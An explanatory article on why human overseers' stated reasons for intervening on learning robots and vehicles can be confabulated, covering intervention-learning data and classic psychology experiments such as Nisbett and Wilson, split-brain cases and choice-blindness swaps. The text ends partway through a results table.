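# Confabulated reasons for human interventions on learning agents

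## What it means for an overseer's stated reason to be wrong

Many robots, automated vehicles and software agents learn while an overseer watches them. The overseer is a person who can stop, correct or override the agent, and any such act is an intervention. Engineers use interventions as training data, and some also ask the overseer afterwards why he or she intervened. The answer is the stated reason. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people can give sincere, fluent and mistaken accounts of why they acted, and usually call this confabulation. An agent that learns from a confabulated reason may draw the wrong lesson from a good intervention.

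A naval engagement near the end of the 1991 Gulf War illustrates most of the problem, though it involved no learning agent. *Sources of Power* (1998), Gary Klein's book on how experienced people make decisions under pressure, describes the incident. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley was the anti-air warfare officer on HMS Gloucester, a British destroyer about 20 miles off Kuwait, when radar picked up a contact coming off the coast. It could have been an American A-6 aircraft returning from a bombing run or an Iraqi Silkworm missile, and the two appeared on radar with the same size and much the same speed. A-6 pilots had been flying home over the Silkworm site, often with their radar and identification signals off. The only dependable difference was altitude, about 1,000 feet for a Silkworm and 2,000 to 3,000 for an A-6, and the radar that first picked up the contact did not measure altitude.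 Riley nevertheless believed within about five seconds that it was a missile. About 44 seconds in, a second radar put the contact at 1,000 feet, and he gave the order to fire on what proved to be a missile.

Klein's team interviewed Riley in 1993. By then he had come to believe that he had extrasensory perception. When the interviewers pressed him on what he had noticed, he said that the contact seemed to be accelerating as it left the coast, whereas A-6s flew at a constant speed. The team checked this after he left. The radar swept about once every four seconds, and it takes three sweeps to see acceleration, because one has to compare two distances. Riley had decided by the second sweep. The tape also showed that the contact covered the same distance between sweeps for its whole course.

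Rob Ellis, of Britain's Defence Research Agency, then proposed another cue. Ground clutter hides a low contact for longer than a high one, so a missile at 1,000 feet would first appear farther out to sea than the higher-flying A-6s Riley was used to. A contact that first appears unusually far from the coast seems to have travelled there fast. On this account, Riley was responding to the missile's altitude but experienced it as speed. When the team put the idea to him, he agreed that they might be right.

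Ellis's account is an inference. It fits the geometry, but nobody could rerun the morning's events with the contact at 3,000 feet to see whether Riley would have stayed calm, and Riley's agreement is weak evidence because he had already accepted ESP and then acceleration as explanations. Klein also reports details that could support a rival explanation. Riley had worked out that the Iraqis would soon lose the Silkworm site and had every reason to fire while they still held it, and he had warned his crew twice, the second time perhaps five minutes before the attack. In that frame of mind, he might have taken almost any contact from that direction for a missile. His early belief that the contact was a missile also had a different cause from his order to fire. He waited for the altitude reading before giving the order, so "it was at 1,000 feet" would have been a good answer to "why did you fire?"

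### How an agent learns from interventions

The basic method does without reasons altogether. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot in this way, within 15 minutes. Every 0.2 seconds the robot takes in an observation *s* and proposes an action *a*ₙ. The overseer either lets it pass or takes the controls and supplies an action *a*ₕ instead. The system then stores five things:

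(*s*, *a*ₙ, *a*ₕ, *I*, *s*′)

Here *I* is 1 if the overseer intervened and 0 if not, and *s*′ is the state that followed. Three assumptions turn these entries into lessons. The human's action was optimal, so the robot should copy it. The action that the human interrupted was undesirable. Actions that the human let pass were acceptable. To apply the second assumption, the method trains a value function *Q*, an estimate of how good each action is in each state, by making the following quantity small wherever the overseer intervened:

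|*Q*(*s*, *a*ₕ) − 1|² + |*Q*(*s*, *a*ₙ) + 1|²

This pushes the value of the human's action towards +1 and the value of the interrupted action towards −1. A further term carries these values back to earlier states, so the robot also learns to avoid what leads up to a takeover.

Other systems use the same kind of data differently. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) divides them into methods that update the robot's whole policy (its rule for choosing actions) and methods that leave the policy fixed and learn a correction on top of it. Sirius, a method of the first kind, treats a takeover as both a demonstration of the right action and evidence of how much the human trusts the robot, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). Researchers now rely less on the assumption that humans correct well. *ROVE* (2026), for example, treats interventions on humanoid robots as mixed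 in quality. Researchers have also begun to ask what triggers interventions, and *Q-OIL* (2026) finds that people tend to step in when the robot's progress stalls.

None of the five stored items is a reason. The fuller log in *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) doesn't include reasons either. It records who made the corrections, when they made them, the corrections themselves, the robot's own action at each one, and enough technical detail to repeat the update exactly. Even the recorded action can be hard to interpret, because some users take over completely while others only nudge the robot. When a user nudges, the recorded action is a blend of the robot's action, weighted by 1 − α, and the human's, weighted by α, so at α = 0.3, 70% of the "correction" is what the robot would have done anyway.

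An intervention gives the training algorithm a situation, a rejected action and usually a better one, and many lessons fit these. The robot may have been too fast, too close, or heading for the wrong object. Enough interventions may settle which, but a stated reason is a shortcut. It can enter training in at least three forms. It can be a label, such as "too close", that the agent learns to predict or that engineers use to sort the examples. It can set a feature weight. If the agent scores situations by a sum *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …, where each *f* is something measurable such as speed or distance from the kerb, then "too fast" increases the penalty on speed. Or it can be text that a language model reads alongside the scene or learns to produce. In every form, the stated reason determines which other situations the intervention affects, so "too fast" changes how the agent drives on streets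 the overseer has never seen.

### Actual causes and hidden cues

To call a stated reason wrong one needs something to compare it with. The natural candidate is the actual cause: a factor without which, other things equal, the intervention would have been less likely. In symbols, *C* is an actual cause of an intervention *I* if

P(*I* | *C*, *K*) > P(*I* | not *C*, *K*)

where *K* stands for everything else about the situation, held fixed. This is a relative of the idea at the root of what philosophers call counterfactual theories of causation, that "*c* caused *e*" means roughly "if *c* had not occurred, *e* would not have occurred". The version with probabilities suits overseers better, since the same person in the same situation will step in on one day and hold back on another.

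A safety driver is in an automated car doing 40 km/h down a residential street. Children are shouting behind a hedge, and the driver hears them through the open window and brakes. The car has cameras and radar but no microphone. When asked why they braked, the driver says the car was going too fast for the street.

Suppose the same approach is repeated many times, with one thing changed each time. At 40 km/h, the driver brakes on 90% of approaches when the children are shouting and on 5% when they are not, so the shouting is an actual cause. With the shouting but at 25 km/h, the driver brakes on 60%. Speed is therefore also an actual cause, but a smaller one, since it changes the probability by 30 percentage points while the shouting changes it by 85. Removing the delivery van across the road changes none of these figures, so the van is not an actual cause, however prominent it may be in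 the camera footage. The driver's answer was true but left out the larger cause.

The shouting is a hidden cue, meaning information that the overseer acted on but the agent cannot observe. Hidden cues cause problems even when the overseer reports their reasons accurately. "I heard children" is the better answer, but nothing in the car's data corresponds to it, whereas "too fast" corresponds to a speed that the car logs many times a second. It is hard to say how much human intervention depends on such cues. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many interventions can be detected from the robot's own data. Its classifier learned from the robot-controlled moments just before people stepped in, and on a task of inserting a marker pen it found 17 of 36 correction onsets from outside its training data. Hidden cues may explain some of the 19 misses, but so may a small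 dataset, a strict threshold or inconsistent human interventions.

The counterfactual test has known defects. Suppose a dog had run into the road at the same moment as the shouting, and either alone would always have made the driver brake. Without one, the driver would still have braked because of the other, so the test wrongly implies that neither was a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in its 2024 revision, reports that over forty years of discussion have cast doubt on any simple analysis of this kind for single events. This is less of a problem for research on overseers, because most studies compare many decisions, and the possible causes do not always occur together. The test also counts too many things as causes, such as the driver being awake and the brake pedal working. People who give reasons select among causes, mostly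 for what the listener does not already know, so a reason is not wrong just because it leaves some causes out.

### Confabulation and rationalization

Confabulation is a sincere but ungrounded account of one's own reasons. The term was first used clinically, for patients who fill gaps in memory. In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2017) applies it to everyday choices and argues that a confabulated explanation is ungrounded, whether or not it is true. Someone with no access to what moved them may give the correct reason by luck and still be confabulating. So a stated reason that matches the actual cause does not prove that the overseer knew the cause.

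In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose among identical pairs of stockings. Bortolotti builds on it to separate three cases that look the same from outside. Sylvia takes the rightmost pair because she falsely believes it is the brightest, and she gives that as her reason. She does not confabulate, because she reports the actual cause of her choice. Roberto confabulates, because he says he took the same pair for its brightness when its position influenced him without his knowing. Position also influences Swati, but she hears "why did you choose this pair?" as a request to defend her choice rather than report its cause, so she mentions brightness as a good reason for buying stockings.

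Riley's case could be like Sylvia's or Roberto's. If Ellis is right that the contact *felt* as though it was accelerating, and that feeling alarmed Riley, then Riley accurately reported a mistaken perception. If the blip's odd position alarmed him first, and he thought of the acceleration only when questioned two years later, then his reason was confabulated. The tape disproves the acceleration in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

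Swati's case is close to rationalization, which Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, defines as coming up with, after acting, the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, distinguishes confabulation from rationalization by purpose. People confabulate mainly to explain themselves, without access to the true explanation, whereas they rationalize mainly to justify themselves and may have access to it. In her example, someone walks past a beggar in icy rain and later thinks that the man would only have spent the money on drugs. The person is rationalizing without confabulating if they could candidly add that the real reason was the bother of digging out a wallet in the rain. More often, people mistake the justification for their motive, and so do both.

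This overlap is probably normal for overseers. An operator who has just stopped an expensive robot, and who answers to a manager, has good reason to hear "why did you stop it?" as "were you right to stop it?". People also feel pressure not to admit ignorance. Jefferson observes that "I felt like it" may be true and still not satisfy people, because it gives a cause when they expect a reason. Some people resist this pressure and give an answer that explains very little but doesn't name a false cause. When one of Klein's colleagues asked nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit how they could tell that a premature baby was developing an infection, they said it was intuition, or experience, and had nothing to add.

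### Five ways for a reason to fail

A stated reason can differ from the actual cause in five ways, only some of which are confabulation. The example is again the driver who braked mainly because of the shouting.

| Failure | What the driver says | What is wrong with it | Confabulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "It was going too fast." | Speed mattered, but the shouting mattered more | Only if the driver believes, without grounds, that speed was the whole reason |
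| Substitution | "The van worried me." | The van was there and made no difference | Yes, if sincere |
| Invention | "A cyclist was pulling out." | There was no cyclist | Yes, if sincere, unless the driver really did brake for a cyclist he or she thought was there |
| Perfunctory entry | Ticks "safety" on a form | The driver made no attempt to explain | No |
| Deliberate misstatement | "Someone stepped off the kerb." | The driver knows this is untrue | No |

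Omission is the hardest error to judge, because every answer leaves something out. It becomes a failure when the missing factor influenced the decision more than the ones the overseer named. People seem especially likely to leave out the absence of something they expected. Klein describes a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house moments before the floor gave way, and who credited a sixth sense. Under close questioning, he recalled that the living room had been too hot for a small kitchen fire and far too quiet for that much heat. The fire was in a basement he did not know about. Klein thinks the lieutenant struggled to explain his decision partly because he was reacting to things that were not happening.

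Whether a reason is substituted or invented affects how it can be checked. A recording of the street would show that the cyclist was imaginary, but the van would appear on it where the driver said it was. Some cases are mixed. Bortolotti imagines a company director who says she hired Tim over Arya because he had more relevant experience, when their CVs show the same amount. Experience is a legitimate factor in hiring, but the difference in experience is invented, and one can discover this only by comparing the CVs.

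Perfunctory entries and deliberate misstatements belong on the list because a database of reasons doesn't show the state of mind behind each entry. For training, sincerity may even matter less than regularity. The learner needs something like an error table, which gives the probability of each stated reason for each actual cause, and a lie and a confabulation can fall in the same cell. But sincerity matters a great deal when deciding how to address the problem. A driver who hides a lapse of attention might admit it if the answer carried no penalty, but that assurance wouldn't help a driver who doesn't know that the shouting made the difference.

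### What the yardsticks can detect

Researchers have used four main standards to judge stated reasons. The first is a planted cause, a factor that an experimenter adds or removes at random. The experimenter measures the factor's effect on what people do and checks whether their explanations mention it. This exposes omission, when people leave out a factor that affected them, and can also expose substitution, when they credit a factor that had no effect. In swapped-choice experiments, the researcher secretly gives people the option they rejected and asks why they picked it. People who don't notice the swap show choice blindness. They give reasons for a choice they never made, but the method doesn't show what drove their original choice.

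Fitted weights are statistical estimates, based on a person's decisions, of how important each factor was to them. Comparing these weights with the importance the person claims for each factor shows what the person overstates or understates across a set of cases, but it cannot identify the cause of a particular intervention. Later records, such as a radar tape, a sensor log or a patient's notes, can show that a factor the overseer named was absent, but if the factor was present, they cannot show that it influenced the decision.

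Each standard also depends on someone having identified and measured the right factor. If a driver brakes on hearing children shout, weights fitted only to camera data will make the braking look random, or perhaps like a response to nearby hedges.

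## Experiments in which the true cause is known

When an experimenter plants a cause, we know what influenced people's behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered the evidence of this kind available by the mid-1970s and added a series of small experiments. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. On this view, people explain themselves by working out what would plausibly have caused such behaviour, much as a bystander would.

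### Stockings, cords and emergencies

Nisbett and Wilson discovered the position effect by accident while trying, without success, to sway shoppers with the smell of garments. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked whether position might have played a part, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look at the interviewer. The 378 people who judged a display of four different nightgowns also tended to favor those on the right.

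The drift isn't universal. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists studies in which people choosing among pens, chairs, pictures or chewing gum favoured the middle. Nisbett and Wilson's argument requires only that position affected choices in this display, but their critics later pointed out that how it affected them matters a great deal.

Their other main example was a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together in as many ways as they could. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. Once someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. The person typically built the pendulum within 45 seconds. When Maier asked where the idea had come from, people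 said that it had just dawned on them, or that it was the only thing left. A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

Maier also used a decoy hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he knew did not help people solve the problem. He showed it to some people before giving them the real hint. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped them and denied that the moving cord had. Forgetting alone can't explain this, since they credited a hint that had not helped.

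The experiments closest to an overseer's situation tested whether people would step in at all. Bibb Latané and John Darley staged emergencies, such as the sound of someone having a seizure in another room, and found that the more people were present, the less likely any one of them was to help. When they asked participants whether the others had influenced them, the answer was always no, though they "asked this question every way we knew how." An overseer in a shared control room might be influenced in the same way and also deny it. But Nisbett and Wilson admit that people have a strong motive to deny that something so trivial decided whether they helped a person in distress, so some of these denials may be rationalization.

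To avoid such motives, they designed duller experiments. In one, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Students who had memorized "ocean–moon", for instance, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorizing the pairs raised the average share of students who gave the target word from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the word pairs, but almost none spontaneously mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

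Some of these answers could be correct. If 20 in every 100 students gave the target word after learning the pair, and 10 in 100 gave it without, then about half of the 20 would have said it anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" could be the whole truth. The experiment can't identify which students these are, because it measures the effect of the planted cause on a group, not on each person. Any trial that randomly varied what overseers saw or heard would have the same limit.

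People also said they were influenced by factors that had no detectable effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one. In another experiment, students read a harrowing passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. Removing the description did not change the reported emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it made the passage more powerful. By contrast, most of the people who watched the film badly out of focus correctly said that this had not affected their ratings, although 27% said it had.

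### Why observers give the same reasons

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer "why?" by judging plausibility, using common theories about causes. Some of these theories are explicit rules ("I stopped because the light was changing"), others are assumptions passed on by a culture, and a few come from noticing which things have occurred together in one's own life. If no theory fits, people look for a cause that resembles the outcome. For example, a loud noise seems like a reason to dislike a film, but position on a table does not seem like a reason to like stockings.

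If that is right, someone who was never in the experiment should give the same reasons as someone who was. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five things: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers made four judgements of the applicant and then said how much each factor had influenced each judgement. Observers who had not read the file answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for that person.

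| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, where common opinion about what should count is clear, but very inaccurate about the rest. Observers did as well as readers on intelligence (0.98) and no better on the rest. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter definition of awareness, which requires a person's report to be both correct and more accurate than that of an observer who has only a general description of the situation.

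The theory also implies that reports will often be right when the real cause was noticeable and plausible and had few plausible rivals, as when a robot arm is visibly about to hit someone. People should misjudge the influence of the order in which they see things, of context, and of things that failed to happen, like the missing noise that alarmed Klein's fire lieutenant. Reports should also become more stereotyped with delay, because people forget the details but keep the common theory.

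The correlations in the counsellor study are weaker evidence than Nisbett and Wilson took them to be. Each compares averages across five factors, so it is calculated from only five points. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.14 from five points runs from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averaging also removes whatever a reader might have known about herself in particular. Suppose the spilled coffee lowered one reader's opinion by three points and another's by one, and both reported this correctly. An observer who guessed two points for each would match their average exactly, despite being wrong about both readers.

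Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected to the statistical tests in several of these experiments. They reanalysed the counsellor study and found clear evidence that readers did have access to their own mental processes. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the "processes" that people supposedly cannot report, and that nothing could count against the theory as stated. This last objection is partly fair. If inaccurate reports show a lack of access, and accurate ones show only a good common theory, then reports alone can never favour introspection. But comparing those reports with observers' explanations makes the theory testable, and later comparisons have gone against Nisbett and Wilson. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite several studies from the 1980s in which people explained their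 own behaviour better than observers did. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found the same with matched observers.

### Split-brain patients

In some neurological patients, the experimenter can know both what prompted an action and that the part of the brain that controls speech never received that prompt. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left half controls speech. A picture shown briefly on the left side of such a patient's view reaches only the right half, which can respond with the left hand but usually can't talk about the picture.

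In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe a test of this kind with a teenage patient known as P.S. They showed his left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene, and asked him to point to matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, which goes with snow. When they asked about his choices, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

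The speaking hemisphere had seen the claw and rightly linked it to the chicken. It had not seen the snow, and it explained the shovel by linking that to the chicken too. P.S. gave both explanations together, so a listener who hadn't seen the slides could not have told which one was a guess.

The case shows that a person can give a fluent and sincere reason with no information about the cause, but not how often people with intact brains do so. Very few people have had the operation, all of them had serious epilepsy beforehand, and P.S. was unusual even among them because his right hemisphere could understand written words. The surgery also guarantees that the person explaining an action has no access to its cause, which is uncertain for everyone else. A safety driver who brakes at the sound of children has connected hemispheres and may remember hearing them. The driver resembles P.S. only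 when the driver has no memory of the sound left.

### Fast actions, judged afterwards

Many interventions take well under a second, which is faster than most people could weigh reasons. In *Retrospective construction of the judgement of free choice* (2009), Simone Kühn and Marcel Brass looked at whether people can tell a decision from a reflex at that speed. Participants pressed a key as fast as they could whenever a stimulus appeared. On some trials a second signal told them to stop, and on others it told them to decide whether to press. If they pressed on a trial where they could decide, they then said whether they had decided to press or had failed to hold back in time.

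Kühn and Brass used reaction times to check participants' reports that they had decided to press a button. When people fail to obey a stop signal, the press was already too far along to stop, and such presses are fast. Pausing to decide takes longer. Yet participants described some presses as decisions even though these were as fast as the failed stops. The most likely explanation is that the finger moved first and the person then mistook the movement for a choice. This is an inference from reaction times, and it can't be certain for any single press. An overseer who hits the stop button in alarm could make the same mistake, and would then be giving reasons for a decision they never made.

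Even when people do choose, part of the cause may precede the event they are reacting to. In *There Is No Free Won't* (Filevich, Kühn and Haggard, 2013), 13 participants chose whether to press a key rapidly after a signal or briefly hold back. Brain activity just before the signal predicted their choice. Even an honest account by an overseer of what was on the screen would leave out such a cause.

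People can also get the order of events wrong. In *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, Bear and Bloom (2016) had participants look at five white circles and quickly choose one mentally. After a varying delay, one circle turned red, and participants reported whether it was the one they had chosen. Since the computer picked the red circle at random, a choice already made should match it one time in five. Participants reported a match significantly more often than that when the circle turned red soon after the choice seemed to have happened. Bear told the news site Inverse that the bias grows as the red circle appears closer to the moment of choice, and that reported matches otherwise fall back to chance. The bias appeared again in a second version with two circles, in which a new circle in the centre matched the colour of one of them and chance was one in two.

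A general preference for red, or a tendency to say yes, would raise the number of matches at every delay, so the fall to chance rules both out. That leaves two explanations. People may still have been undecided when the circle changed, chosen the red one, and then felt that they had picked it beforehand. Or they may have made no choice and afterwards believed that they had. In both cases, something that happened later influenced a choice that people experienced as coming earlier.

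An overseer making the same error would say "I stopped it because it lurched" when the lurch came after their hand had begun to move. But people picking a circle have no reason to prefer one over another, whereas an overseer usually has reasons for intervening. In Neuroscience News' *You May Have Already Decided to Read This Article*, Bear left open whether the illusion is a quirk of perception that occurs only in the laboratory. The error also spans a fraction of a second, so it could make someone confuse the order of a lurch and a button press, but it couldn't make them cite an obstacle that appeared a minute later.

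### When people can report accurately

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepted most of Nisbett and Wilson's findings but rejected the conclusion they drew from them. In Ericsson and Simon's model, people can report what they paid attention to if it is still in short-term memory, which holds a small amount of information for a few seconds. Information that has passed into long-term memory is harder to retrieve, and retrieving it depends on the right prompt. People have to infer an answer when they are asked about something they never attended to, which Ericsson and Simon note is often the case with questions about motives and reasons.

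They advised having people think aloud while they work, or questioning them immediately afterwards about what they remember of that occasion. Reports gathered this way fit behaviour closely. In one experiment where people sorted cards and gave a reason for each placement, the reason was consistent with the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. In another, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. These tasks suit the method, since people sort cards by consciously trying out a rule. The results show that people can report a rule they are deliberately following, but they don't extend to a hunch about a robot.

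In one study that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, people took electric shocks after swallowing a dummy pill. Those who expected the pill to cause palpitations and trembling tolerated four times as much current as the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. The experimenter then told each of them that he had taken more shock than average and asked why. A typical answer was that he had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 reported having attributed their symptoms to the pill. Ericsson and Simon doubt that people would hear this question as a request to remember something. It asks a person to explain how he differs from people in another group, and no one can remember that difference because no one was in both groups.

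They also reinterpreted Maier's cord experiment. People who said that the solution had come to them in a single step did not report the hint, whereas everyone who described more than one step did. On this account, people failed to report the hint when it led them to the answer so directly that they hardly noticed it as a step. This explains well why some people did not mention the moving cord. It explains less well the reports of people who saw the decoy, because they not only omitted the real cause but also named a false one.

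This defence of verbal reports gives only limited support for relying on the reasons experienced overseers report. Ericsson and Simon expect people to report little when they recognize a situation and act on it at once, or when long practice has made a process automatic. Chess grandmasters thinking aloud tend to leave out the information that led them straight to a move. A veteran who stops a robot on sight is acting in a similar way, while a trainee working through a checklist would have more to report. Pressing for an answer can also produce a false one. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who had learned to predict from patterns whether he would win at a wheel of fortune. He said he didn't know how the winning and losing patterns differed, but when the experimenters insisted, he described a difference incorrectly.

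### Whether "better quality" was a true reason

Newell and Shanks set four conditions for a test of awareness. It should be *reliable*, meaning that people's answers do not depend on what the experimenter seems to want or what would make them look good. It should be *relevant*, covering only information that bears on the behaviour, and *immediate*. It should also be *sensitive*, giving people the same cues when they explain an action as they had when they performed it. A form filled in at the end of a shift, away from the robot, would fail at least the conditions of immediacy and sensitivity.

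Newell and Shanks argue that the stockings experiment fails on relevance. Following a suggestion by Smith and Miller, they distinguish a proximal cause, which is what a person has in mind at the moment of choice, from a distal cause, which comes earlier and works through the proximal one. A shopper might examine the pairs one at a time from left to right, as Wilson and Nisbett confirmed people did, and switch to each new pair unless it is worse than the current favourite. If no pair is worse than the one before, the shopper ends up with the rightmost pair after judging only quality. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

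If shoppers applied the rule strictly, they would all choose the rightmost pair, but some chose others. People comparing identical stockings will sometimes imagine a difference. Suppose that at each comparison the shopper is equally likely to find the new pair better or worse than the favourite. The first pair then wins only if it survives three comparisons, with a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 8. The last pair has to win only one comparison, so its probability is 1 in 2. This four-to-one ratio is very close to what Nisbett and Wilson found, yet it assumes shoppers who attend only to quality and have no preference for the right-hand side. The position effect can therefore be explained without a hidden attraction to the right, although the match doesn't prove that shoppers chose this way.

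"It was the best quality" may truthfully describe what the shopper was judging, but it is wrong about the stockings, which did not differ. It is also incomplete, because the same shopper would probably have chosen a different pair if someone had shuffled them beforehand. Position therefore remains an actual cause in the sense used here, even if it worked only through the order of inspection. Newell and Shanks say that to establish that shoppers were unaware of how they chose, one would have to show that they deny comparing the pairs in sequence, and Nisbett and Wilson never asked. An experimenter could also separate order from position by handing over the pairs in an order that didn't match their places on the table.

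*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, then fault people for failing to introspect on those causes. The distinction matters to psychologists studying what people are aware of, but it is less useful for predicting the next choice. A system that learned from these shoppers to look for better stitching would find none, while one that knew the order in which they inspected the items would predict their choices fairly well.

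Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence for unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. Several commentators disagreed and thought their selection of studies was partial. The decoy hint is hard for Newell and Shanks to explain, because a person who credits a useless cue is not simply reporting a more immediate cause in the same causal chain. The safest reading is that people often know what they were attending to and comparing, but often don't know what influenced the comparison.

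### Why there is no rate for ordinary decisions

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that participants in their own experiments were "virtually never accurate", but also that they had chosen the situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. They looked for factors that would influence people without being suspected, and for factors that people would wrongly believe had influenced them. Most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and their predictions were generally no better than the participants' reports. Because even two psychologists misjudged these factors, the experiments are a poor guide to how accurately people report an obvious reason for intervening, such as a pedestrian in the road.

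The experiments also test people's explanations against only one planted factor. Someone who wrongly denies that position mattered may be right about the other reasons for the choice, and Nisbett and Wilson concede that their participants may often have been right that another factor mattered more. The experiments with split-brain patients and split-second key presses are even less like a typical decision, because the patients cannot access the cause and the key presses leave almost no time to notice it.

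How often an overseer's stated reason is right depends on the mixture of cases. Let *h* be the share of interventions whose main cause is hard to notice, *a* the accuracy of stated reasons in those cases, and *b* their accuracy in the others. The overall accuracy is then

*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*

In a made-up example, people state the right reason for 10% of interventions whose causes are hard to notice (*a*) and 95% of the rest (*b*). If 5% of interventions have hard-to-notice causes (*h*), about 91% of stated reasons will be right. If half do, about 53% will be. Planted-cause experiments provide some evidence about *a* but not about *h*, because the experimenter sets *h* when choosing what to plant.

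## Experiments in which the choice is secretly swapped

Secretly swapping people's choices can show which individuals gave a wrong reason, which planting a cause rarely does. If someone picks one option, receives the other and explains the choice by a feature that only the option they received has, their reason is wrong.

### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to swap participants' choices. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces and asked which one the participant found more attractive. On some trials, a second card showing the other face was hidden behind each photograph. When the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with a sleeve. About two seconds later, the participant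 picked up the photograph of the face they had rejected and explained why they had chosen it.

Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs, and the swaps came on the 7th, 10th and 14th. The experimenters asked for reasons on these trials and on three without a swap. Some participants had two seconds to decide, some had five, and some had unlimited time. The experimenters excluded two people who had seen how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants objected at once to 46 of them (13%), and even those who had unlimited time and saw dissimilar faces caught no more than 27%. Afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the suspect pictures. Even when every sign of detection is counted, participants caught at most 26% of the swaps. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% thought they would have spotted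 such a trick.

Raters then compared the reasons for swapped and real choices without knowing which were which. The two sets were about equally long, detailed, emotional and confident. People were no more likely to laugh or say "I don't know" after a swap. They questioned their motives aloud more often, but in only 5% of the reports on swapped choices. Some of these reports mentioned a feature that only the swapped-in face had, like dark hair when the person had picked a blonde woman. Others could only be about the original choice, as when someone praised a woman's smile while looking at a photo of a solemn one. Others would have fitted either face.

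### Jam, tea and moral opinions

Faces are hard to describe, so the same laboratory tried the method on shoppers choosing between jams and between teas. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket and tested 180 people. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different jam in each half. After each tasting, an experimenter closed the jar and turned it over while putting it back. When shoppers chose a favourite and tasted it again, they got the other jam. The tea trials worked the same way, except that shoppers smelled the tea instead of tasting it.

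Shoppers caught no more than half of the swaps, even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, or the teas smelled of mango and of Pernod, an aniseed drink. Those who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as people who had received what they chose. The researchers promised half the shoppers their favourite as a gift because they expected this to make them pay closer attention. The promise made no difference for jam, and shoppers who expected free tea caught fewer swaps than tea shoppers who were promised nothing (20% against 46%).

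Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, moved on to opinions that people might be expected to know they held. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles and others rated issues in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale. Some statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When the participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath, so "forbidden" became "permitted" while the rating stayed the same. The participant then turned back to the first page, read out some of the answers and explained them.

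Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Three raters unanimously agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with extreme ratings were more likely to notice, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of a 1 or a 9. The experimenter may have contributed to this. After the participant read out a reversed statement, the experimenter summed up the supposed opinion in a question beginning "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that". This made clear what the rating implied, but it also meant that the person running the survey attributed the wrong view to the participant.

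| What people chose or rated | Swaps caught at once | Swaps caught by any measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 13% | At most 26% |
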